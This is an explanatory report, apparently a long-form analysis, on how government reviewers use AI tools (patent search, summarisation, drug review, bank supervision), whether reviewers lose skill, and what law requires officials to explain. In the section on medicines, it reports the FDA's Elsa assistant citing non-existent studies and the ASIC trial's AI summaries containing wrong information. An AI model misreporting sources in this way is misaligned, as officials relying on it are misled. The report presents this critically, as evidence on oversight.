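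Working examiners should do better than the volunteers without guidance, since most of them already have the expertise that the researchers had to supply. But their expertise may be closer to a volunteer's when an application falls outside their field. Examiners told GAO that the office's classification system often sends them such applications, and that reassignment takes so long that many examine them anyway. One pointed out that CRISPR, a gene-editing method, wasn't common when they took their degree.

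### What US examiners have to do, and what they think of it

Until recently, examiners could choose whether to use SimSearch, except in some technology groups that required it. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo to all examiners dated 24 October 2025, made it mandatory for every utility application (the type for ordinary inventions) and every plant application. Examiners must also record the query, and the printed search history then lists every document the query returned.

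The record proves that an examiner ran the search, but not that they read the results. An examiner who thinks the tool is useless can run it, file the printout and carry on as before.

Many examiners did think so, at least before the rule. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) reports a survey of 8,805 examiners, of whom 1,822 responded. Of the respondents who had used SimSearch, 36% were satisfied with it. The figure was 40% for a related feature that finds documents similar to one the examiner has picked. Because most examiners didn't respond, dissatisfied examiners may be overrepresented. In the USPTO's own 2023 surveys, examiners said the AI tools made examination take longer and were not yet useful.

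In *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) found the same complaints in 134 AI-related discussions on a Reddit forum for patent examiners. Some users described similarity search as unreliable and said they rarely used it. Forum users may not be typical examiners, some may not be examiners, and what people say online may not match what they do. Still, three quite different sources indicate that many examiners distrusted the tool.

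It is less clear whether they were right to. Satisfaction mostly reflects how many irrelevant documents examiners have to read. An examiner who sees nine irrelevant documents in a list of ten will call it a bad list, even if the tenth defeats the claim and no keyword search would have found it. Most of these complaints also date from before the mandate, and the office says it updates its models regularly.

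The USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on its AI search tool by July 2024. According to the inspector general, it tracked how many examiners used the tool but did not measure whether their searches improved. GAO also found that examiners had run more than 1.3 million AI queries by September 2023, but that the office had not assessed whether these helped them find more appropriate prior art. The inspector general reported that the office had begun collecting information on the tool's value but had not finished.

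### Why a share of citations proves little

Jamie Holcombe, the USPTO's chief information officer, said that 30% of references result from using SimSearch, which is the figure that sounds most like a measure of success. The National Law Review, which reports the figure, points out that nobody outside the office knows how many of these are the primary references behind a rejection rather than background reading.

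The share of an examiner's citations that come from SimSearch does not show how much the tool helped. Suppose three of the ten documents she cites, or 30%, came from SimSearch. If she would have found all three by keyword anyway, the tool added nothing except perhaps some speed. But if one of them defeats the claim and she would never have found it herself, the tool prevented a bad patent.

The share of citations that come from SimSearch can rise while the search gets worse. For example, an examiner might cite eight documents from keyword searches and two from SimSearch, a share of 20%. The next year, short of time, she does half as much keyword searching and cites four documents from it and the same two from SimSearch. The share rises to 33%, but the four documents she no longer finds may have included the important one.

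A high share doesn't show overreliance either. An examiner who reads a document, sees that it describes the invention and cites it has used the tool properly. Overreliance in a search means concluding that no closer document exists because the tool didn't return one. That mistake produces no citation, so the share can't reveal it.

Citations also leave out documents that influenced the examiner but were not used in a rejection. According to the National Law Review, examiners in the pilot programme must consider the documents the software finds but need to list only those they rely on to reject a claim.

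A better measure would separate the steps, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Novel or Not?* for AI agents that carry out patent searches by themselves. They used 1,000 US applications and a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. For each application, they recorded how many of the documents cited by the real examiner the agent found in its search, opened, and used in its decision. Even strong frontier models had difficulty finding the prior art. The accuracy of the final decision did not fully reflect the quality of the examination, because an agent can correctly reject a claim on the wrong evidence.

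The same three counts would show where a human examiner's search goes wrong. The tool failed if the decisive document was never on SimSearch's list, while a listed document that the examiner didn't open is a case of underreliance. The USPTO's new search records contain the lists, so when a court finds a patent invalid, someone could check whether the decisive document was listed. This would take years, and people challenge only a small and unusual group of patents in court.

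The examiner's citations are a convenient answer key for such tests, but not a very good one. *Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019) notes that examiners can judge only the documents that their keyword searches found. A tool that found a better document than the ones the examiner cited would get no credit for it. A model trained on past citations may also learn to miss what examiners have tended to miss.

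The USPTO has already used a study design that would avoid most of these problems. In a 2024 test of the lists of prior art that applicants submit, one group of experienced examiners decided whether the invention was patentable before reading the list. In the preliminary results, about 93% left their first decision unchanged after reading it. If examiners also made a first decision before seeing SimSearch results, the office would learn how often the tool changes a decision, and a second examiner could judge whether the change was an improvement.

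### The European approach

The European Patent Office (EPO)'s PreSearch tool gives examiners a ranked list of documents at the start of their work. According to Aledo Lopez in *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, it combines several methods. Some compare the meaning of texts, as SimSearch does, after translating everything into English. Others look for distinctive terms, follow chains of citations, or add documents that applicants and other patent offices have cited.

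This mixture should be harder to defeat with odd wording. If an examiner in Tokyo has already found the old bicycle alarm, PreSearch can pick it up from the citation, whatever the applicant calls the invention. The advantage is smaller when the EPO is the first office to search, because there are no citations from other offices to use.

Showing patent examiners a list of plausible documents before they search could also narrow their search, because they may never try the query that would have found a better document. This is speculation, but an office could test it by showing some examiners the list only after they have done their own search. In the child-protection studies, the problem seemed to be showing the score too late, when teams could do little with it.

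Aledo Lopez, the EPO's chief operating officer, writes that AI brings more consistent searches, broader coverage and higher-quality citations, but gives no figures. He also stresses that examiners decide which documents are relevant. This protects applicants from irrelevant documents on the list but doesn't help examiners find relevant ones that the list omits.

### The Australian trial of AI summaries

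Securities regulators have a different task, since much of the information they need is in documents that companies and others send them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) ran one of the few trials to compare a language model with the agency's own staff. Amazon Web Services carried it out between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's account, quoted by interest.co.nz.

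Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes a trial in which AWS tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The instructions were to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation. ASIC staff wrote their own summaries from the same instructions, and reviewers marked both sets without knowing which was which.

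The AI summaries in ASIC's trial did worse on every criterion, according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*. Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphasis in some of the summaries, which turned out to be the AI's. The trial's report said that AI summaries could create extra work, because staff would have to check the facts or because the original explained things better. Money Management's *ASIC tests AI usage to read public submissions* reports that an ASIC official told senators the results were "not sufficiently good" to use the technique in that way.

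The blind comparison with staff is the best feature of the trial. The Home Office's failure rates for asylum summaries have no such comparison, so it is hard to know whether caseworkers' own notes would have failed less often. But the trial is a poor guide to what regulators would get from AI today, because it used only five documents and Llama2-70B is very old by the standards of late 2026. AWS warned that other models might perform differently, and promising new ones came out during the trial, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

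The trial also measured only the summaries. Nobody made a regulatory decision from them, so it is unknown whether an ASIC official with a bland summary would have missed something important or opened the submission to find out more. Testing a better model the same way would not answer this question, even if the model scored higher than staff on every criterion.

### Medicines and bank supervision

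The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, introduced an assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. Its uses include summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. In its announcement, the FDA emphasised speed, including faster reviews of clinical trial plans. In July, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist.

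A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but a side effect left out of a summary is harder to notice, as with the asylum summaries. The time saved and the staff's accounts don't show how often reviewers act on either kind of error. There seems to be no published measurement of Elsa's effect on reviewers' judgement.

The same appears to be true of bank supervision. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has a tool called Heimdall that reads questionnaires about people whom banks want to appoint to senior positions. The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors around the world, has compiled an inventory of how authorities use generative AI. Supervisors can use such an inventory to see what others have tried, but to learn whether Heimdall improves decisions, the ECB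 would have to compare supervisors who used it with others who read the same questionnaires unaided.

Such a comparison would be hard to score because supervisors rarely learn the right answer. If the ECB approves a weak candidate and the bank does well anyway, nothing reveals the mistake. The ECB could instead add known problems to old or invented questionnaires, such as a past conviction that one answer mentions and another omits, and count how many supervisors notice them with and without the tool. The FDA could run the same test with side effects. Time saved is much easier to record, which may be why agencies report it first.

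## Do reviewers lose skill when they use the tools?

The European Central Bank could use a test with planted problems to find out whether its supervisors notice more with Heimdall than without it, but the test wouldn't measure whether five years of relying on Heimdall had made them worse at reading a questionnaire by themselves.

The closest evidence comes from other professions, and it is mixed. Accountants at one firm could no longer do a task that software had done for them for seven years. Polish doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before, but Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after their AI was taken away. In short experiments, people often learn less when they have help, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

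### Three effects that look alike

If Dana Price's reviewer misses the word "loan" while the software is down, the reviewer may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but have got into the habit of skimming.

To find out which, an agency needs files with known answers. It has to test reviewers without the tool before they start using it and again later, and test a comparison group that never had it at the same times. Otherwise a change in the rules or a harder set of files could look like a loss of skill. These invented scores show what each effect would look like:

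| | Unaided at the start | Unaided after two years | Comparison group after two years | Unaided, with a bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Skill never acquired | 45% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Skill kept, less effort | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

The before-and-after test identifies recruits who never learned the skill, but it can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. To tell those two apart, the agency has to give reviewers a reason to try, or measure how fast they recover without the tool. For example, a reviewer who is back at 80% after a week without it had not lost much skill.

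The comparison group also matters. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that people who practised with AI can later do worse than people who practised without it, even if neither group got worse. The recruits in the table gained five points while their colleagues gained 30. The tool limited how much they learned, but they didn't lose any skill. Trattner also recommends testing people on new cases and after a delay, because a test straight after using AI may pick up an effect that soon wears off.

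### Why a better tool makes checking harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator's skills fade without use, and handling an unusual situation takes more skill than routine operation.

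In 1,000 files, a reviewer has 100 chances to catch an error if the tool's error rate is 10%, but only ten if it is 1%. If those ten errors are of five different kinds, the reviewer sees each kind about twice. The reviewer could still practice judging files by working through the other 990 from the original documents, but the agency bought the tool to save that work.

Reviewers also need more skill to improve on the better tool. Reviewer B, in the earlier example, caught 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly rejected about 5.6% of its correct recommendations, which was just good enough to beat accepting everything. With the same skill and a tool that is right on 990 of 1,000 files, B catches six of the ten errors but wrongly rejects about 55 correct recommendations. B then gets 94% of the files right, while accepting everything would get 99% right. To match that, B could wrongly reject no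 more than six of the 990 correct recommendations.

The better tool is still a reasonable purchase, even if reviewers lose skill. A reviewer who has lost all skill and signs every file lets ten errors through with it, while B let through 40 with the old tool. Lost skill does the most harm when the tool suddenly gets worse. Suppose a change in benefit law makes the tool wrong on 100 files again. A reviewer who still catches 60% of errors would miss 40, and one whose catch rate has dropped to 20% would miss 80.

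Accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton developed their theory of technology dominance in 1998, after big professional firms had promoted expert systems and then almost completely abandoned them. The first part of the theory covers who relies on a tool. Among people with little or moderate experience, those with less experience rely on it more. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, they know the tool well, and it works through a problem much as they would.

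The second part of the theory holds that experts decide better with a tool that matches their expertise, and that novices using an expert's tool are more likely to decide badly because they cannot judge its output. The theory also predicts that, over the long run, continued use deskills professionals and slows the growth of knowledge in their field.

*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) explains how deskilling happens. Experts who leave a task to a tool go through a "skill layoff", which moves them back towards the level of a novice and makes them prone to a novice's mistakes. Novices who use a tool just to get through the work gain only a superficial understanding of the work, but they learn more from a tool that shows them the patterns behind the cases. Opaque tools make deskilling more likely because even an expert can't see how the tool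 used the information.

This account is plausible, and several studies support its claim about who relies on tools. Its claim about deskilling predicts that skill will decline, but not how quickly or by how much, so a tiny loss would fit the theory as well as a severe one.

### Seven years of automated accounts

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm used a program to account for its clients' fixed assets, which are long-lived property whose loss of value must be recorded every year. In that country, tax forms and company accounts treat this loss differently, and the law gives little practical guidance. A mismatch can build up for years and become hard to trace. Like many benefits and tax officials, accountants learn their work mainly by doing it.

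After seven years, the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling to do the work without it. The firm had to rebuild the skill through slow learning on the job. The researchers had come to ask about automation in general and learned of the problem in the first interviews.

They attribute the loss of skill to a vicious circle. The accountants relied on the program and became complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and stopped assessing its output. That made them more dependent on it. Staff and managers may not notice such a loss while the software works, so an agency can't tell from good results with a tool whether its reviewers could manage without it.

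*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may have been right about the benefits, since seven years of saved labour could easily outweigh an unpleasant period of relearning.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. Nobody tested the accountants before the program arrived or after it was gone, so the size of the loss is unknown. Some of the accountants' difficulties may have come from the extra workload. Three of those with some fixed-asset duties had been at the firm for five years or less, less time than the firm had used the program. If they struggled, it may be because they never learned the manual method there.

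Research on auditors suggests the same, but it concerns software that dictates the steps of the work. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) describe audit systems so restrictive that experienced auditors felt unable to use their knowledge to decide where to look. They also cite Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in which such systems appear to have limited what accounting professionals learned early in their careers. These systems are more like the Veterans Affairs screens that show each requirement as satisfied than like a risk score.

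It is still unclear whether public officials lose skill when they use the tools. The studies of child-protection teams, employment caseworkers and patent examiners recorded what people decided, or what they thought of their tools, while the tools were in use. None of the studies tested the same officials unaided before and after years of use and compared them with colleagues who had no tool.

Studies that follow people over time also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times in six months, while daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. But the 21 to 36 people who answered were partly different each time, and there was no group without AI, so the results can't show whether anyone's problem-solving got worse.

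### Can an organisation go back?

The accounting firm relearned its skill because it had switched off the program and had no choice. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models what happens when people can choose. Each person has a skill *s* between 0 and 1. It changes at the rate

λ(1 − *s*) when they work without AI, and −λ*s* when they work with it,

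where λ sets how fast people learn and forget. Unaided work is worth *s*, AI-assisted work is worth a fixed amount *b*, and people tend to copy colleagues whose work is worth more.

In a population of experts, whose work is worth 1, AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. Going back is much harder because someone who gives up AI after long use has almost no skill at first and does worse than everyone around them, so nobody wants to copy them. In one of Lambiotte's examples, unaided work spreads again only if *b* falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, experts would stay experts and people who depend on AI would stay dependent. How far *b* has to fall depends on how fast people relearn the skill, not on how fast they lost it.

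The model is purely mathematical and uses no workplace data. It also describes people who copy each other, whereas an agency can order everybody to practise. But it shows why waiting for reviewers to abandon a tool that has got worse could be a mistake, since each of them would do even worse at first without it.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

Doctors who search the bowel for growths have an unusually good measure of skill, the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Even so, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

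*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the software on some days but not others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

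A fall of this size is unlikely to be chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. However, the study had no comparison clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations as before. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

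One result suggests that the patients may be part of the explanation. With the AI switched on, the same clinics had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was also lower than before they had any AI. If the software helps, or at least does no harm, assisted doctors should have matched their old rate. Either they had become worse even with help, or there was less to find. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.)

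Critics also object that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider this hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The first point is weak, because adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate and just missed statistical significance. The second point is stronger, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are also compatible with a fall of almost half.

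Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they kept practising. Reduced effort seems more likely than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. In reply to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating.

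A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels aren't comparable with the Polish ones:

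| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | AI off, but in use on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. The average rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but it was pushed up because some of the doctors who found fewer polyps did very few examinations in the last phase. The change was close to zero after allowing for differences between doctors.

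They suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI has gone. This would fit with doctors making less effort on the days without AI because they knew it would be back. But the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI either, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Their results are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. This trial had no comparison group either, so the less experienced doctors could have lost some skill by using the AI and gained as much from two years of practice.

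### When experimenters take the help away

Experiments can assign AI help at random, which neither colonoscopy study did for its before-and-after comparison. Trattner summarises several from 2026. Liu and colleagues found that people who briefly had AI help with mathematics and reading gave up more easily and did worse immediately afterwards without it. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI help learned less of an unfamiliar code library. By contrast, Karny and colleagues (2024) found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting benefit in a decision-making task.

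Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, show how easily such results can look like deskilling. They had 124 adults put six objects in order by following a set of clues. Everyone worked without help at the start and end. For 20 minutes in between, one group had no AI, and two groups could spend points to have an always-correct assistant reveal an object's position. The group that needed fewer points per request asked for help about twice as often as the other.

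Once the AI was removed, all three groups were equally accurate. The group that had used cheap AI was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that had never had AI. But all the groups had improved since the start. The number of objects correctly placed per minute rose by 1.95 without AI and by 1.32 with cheap AI, a difference that was only weakly significant. Cheap AI may have slowed people's learning, but it didn't make them lose skill.

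People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers controlled for time spent working alone and initial ability. Participants chose how long to work alone, so the greater improvement could partly reflect motivation. Wu and colleagues also found that people were faster with AI than they later were without it. An agency that judges recruits by their assisted work could therefore overestimate how well they would work unassisted.

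Experiments like these show that help can reduce effort and learning within an hour, but not what happens to a reviewer over a career. The participants were learning something new, whereas an experienced reviewer has practised for years and may forget slowly. A loss of speed after 20 minutes could add up over the years or vanish after a day. Training, colleagues and promotions to different work could also offset a loss or hide it.

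Research on pilots provides some evidence about longer-term effects. According to Margondai and colleagues, cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviewers' work depends almost entirely on cognitive skills like these.

### Recruits who start with the tool

Experienced reviewers who lose some skill may regain it quickly. Recruits may have no such skill to regain, because people often learn the job through the routine reading that a tool takes over. An agency can therefore lose skill through turnover even if no individual reviewer forgets anything. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and their replacements all learn with the tool, then after seven years about 48% of the staff (0.9⁷) will have ever worked without it.

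The longest-running evidence on learners comes from schools. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. Homework scores are much like a recruit's assisted output, whereas the exams tested what students could do alone. The students weren't assigned to AI at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences.

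Reviewers don't necessarily lose skill when they use the tools. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to rule out that the better trainees happened to get the AI. But the result fits the theory that novices learn from tools that show them patterns. Each time the software draws a box around a growth, the trainee sees what a growth looks like and can examine it straight away.

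The design of the tool seems to matter in mathematics as well. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), school students who had unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had none. A version that guided students through the problem largely avoided this harm.

New reviewers can learn little from most extraction tools. Someone who sees only "income: £940" on the screen does not learn how to tell a loan from income. If the tool highlighted each payment on the bank statement and showed the rule it had applied, recruits would see dozens of worked examples a day, some of them wrong. An agency would have to test whether recruits studied the examples or just clicked through them.

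### Skills a reviewer can do without

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few drivers of automatic cars miss being able to change gears by hand, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time away from learning useful ones. Most earlier warnings about tools that do mental work for us have turned out to be exaggerated. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

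Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to the Polish doctors in a letter with the same title as the study. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on seeing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

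That is reasonable in principle, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had become better at anything else. The comparison with calculators is also weaker than it looks, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to add up, whereas an extraction tool selects the amounts, for example when it counts the £300 from Dana's sister as income.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues more usefully treat lost skill as a problem when people remain accountable for a task that they no longer understand well enough to respond if the automation fails. For reviewers, this means asking whether someone who lacked a particular skill could still tell that the tool had made a mistake.

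Adding up twelve months of payments passes this test, since a spreadsheet can check the total. Typing figures into a form and remembering the number of a policy note also pass. An agency can let reviewers lose these skills, provided it has another way to do the tasks when the system is down.

Reviewers need to be able to read a bank statement, because the word "loan" appears nowhere else. They also need to know the rules well enough to spot a case that falls under an exception, and to know what a complete file looks like, so that they notice when a self-employed cleaner has claimed for no cleaning supplies. They have to be able to ask a claimant questions that the tool didn't include. In the patent-search experiment, reviewers also needed knowledge of the field to find documents that the software had ranked too low.

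A reviewer can have all of these skills and still not use them. Some of the Californian caseworkers probably knew the food-assistance rules but accepted the chatbot's answers when they conflicted with those rules. Practice without the tool might maintain this knowledge, but a reviewer also needs enough confidence in it to disagree with a tool that is nearly always right.

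## What does the law require officials to explain?

The law often requires an agency to tell the affected person the grounds for its decision. This *duty to give reasons* is only a partial check on overreliance. An official who hasn't read the file should find it hard to justify the result, but a court sees only what the official wrote. Officials can sometimes write adequate reasons after a glance at the file, and studying it carefully doesn't guarantee that their reasons will be adequate.

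The clearest examples are Canadian visa cases. Judges have set aside refusals made up of unexplained template sentences, but have shown little interest in how software shaped the officer's work. In the US, inspectors found faults in nearly all the notices software had sent to veterans' survivors. In Britain, three barristers have argued that asylum seekers have a right to see the AI summaries of their interviews.

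### Reasons, explanations and oversight

Reasons let the person affected by a decision contest it and let a court check it. Having to give reasons is also supposed to discipline officials, who must find grounds that will stand up to scrutiny.

If Dana Price's letter says that DWP reduced her payment because it counted £300 from her sister as earnings, she can reply with the bank statement that shows the word "loan". If the letter says only that her income was higher than she declared, she has to guess which payment DWP means. A tribunal also couldn't tell whether DWP applied the right rule to the £300 without knowing what DWP thought the money was.

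People often confuse the duty to give reasons with two other duties:

| Duty | What it would mean in Dana's case | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | DWP tells her that it counted the £300 as earnings | How the tool came to label the money that way |
| Explain the algorithm | DWP tells her which data the tool used and how the data affected the output | Whether the reviewer had good grounds for agreeing |
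| Provide human oversight | A reviewer is able to check the output and reject it | Telling Dana anything |

An agency can meet any one of these duties without meeting the others. For example, its letter can fully state the grounds for a decision even though nobody checked the tool, or a reviewer can work carefully and still send a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

### The European Union

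Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own bodies, such as the European Central Bank, to give reasons for their decisions. National officials have a similar duty when they apply EU law, because the EU's Court of Justice treats giving reasons as a general principle of that law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The article seems not to apply to reviewers' decisions, since a human makes them.

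The Court of Justice made that less certain in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant scored by a German credit agency, and the agency argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a private lender, but the same reasoning could apply to a public body whose caseworkers nearly always follow a risk score. Such a body might have to show that its caseworkers exercise independent judgement, which it can't do with an agreement rate alone.

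In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for them to understand which of their data were used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that Dana's risk score would have been low without the £300.

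Under the GDPR, a claimant's right to learn how the tool works comes from Article 15 and is tied to the kind of automated decisions covered by Article 22. That right weakens as the human review becomes more meaningful.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine visa and asylum applications. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision based on the system's output a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Of the EU's rules, this comes closest to requiring an agency to explain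 how its officials used a tool.

Article 14 will not apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, under the Act's *Article 113* as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk obligations the regulation's most consequential change.

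It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, doesn't list it among the exceptions, so it seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to these systems until December 2027. An agency that receives a request before then could argue that none of them yet counts as high-risk.

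The Act exempts certain systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. Some extraction tools may therefore be exempt. A tool that summarises a file is arguably preparatory, even though the summary may determine which facts the reviewer considers.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written application must give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial explains itself. Formal hearings require fuller findings. Courts judge the decision on the grounds the agency gave. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision.

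Congress has set more detailed requirements for veterans' claims. Under 38 U.S.C. § 5104, a decision notice from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must identify the issues decided and summarise the evidence and the law. It must also list any findings in the claimant's favour and explain how to obtain the evidence. If VA denies the claim, the notice must identify the requirements the claimant didn't meet.

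UK common law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges often impose one where fairness requires it, as the House of Lords did in *Doody* (1993) for prisoners serving life sentences. Specific regulations cover many other decisions. For example, if DWP's notice to Dana doesn't include reasons, she has a month to ask for a written statement of them.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The new rules apply to significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement", and entitle people to information about the decision, a chance to respond to it, and human intervention. The Act doesn't specify how much a reviewer must do for involvement to be meaningful, although it makes the extent of profiling a relevant factor. It would be hard to argue that a reviewer who signs whatever the tool drafts is meaningfully involved, but the signed letter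 may look the same as a careful reviewer's.

### Canada's standard and the Chinook spreadsheet

In a *judicial review*, a Canadian court checks whether an official's decision was lawful, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. Courts follow *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court judgment, under which the judge starts from the official's reasons and asks whether they are justified, transparent and intelligible. The reasons can be short, as visa officers' usually are, but they must address the most important evidence.

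In 2018, Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, a tool that runs in Microsoft Excel, to cope with a growing number of applications for temporary visas. One part displays information from the department's case system, such as age and marital status, in columns. The officer can open the application documents alongside it. Another part offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the case. Officers can also write working notes, which a user manual compares to post-it notes. Every day, the department deletes the material that the tool generates.

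*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the department says Chinook contains no AI and doesn't recommend decisions. Chinook can still encourage overreliance. An officer may decide from the columns without opening the applicant's letter and, because the reasons are ready-made, doesn't have to write anything about the letter either.

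In the early cases, applicants who challenged the use of the software lost. Karas and Asadi describe *Haghshenas* (2023), in which the court found that an officer had made the decision and that the use of AI had no bearing on whether it was reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a refusal made up largely of template language that appeared to come from Chinook, because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had barely responded to the applicant's study plan. The judge noted that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but didn't find that this had happened.

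### A refusal set aside without asking about the software

The fullest discussion of Chinook is in the Federal Court's decision in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had a place on a master's course in management in Canada. She explained in her study plan that COVID-19 had halted her production business and that she wanted the skills to set up a profitable one.

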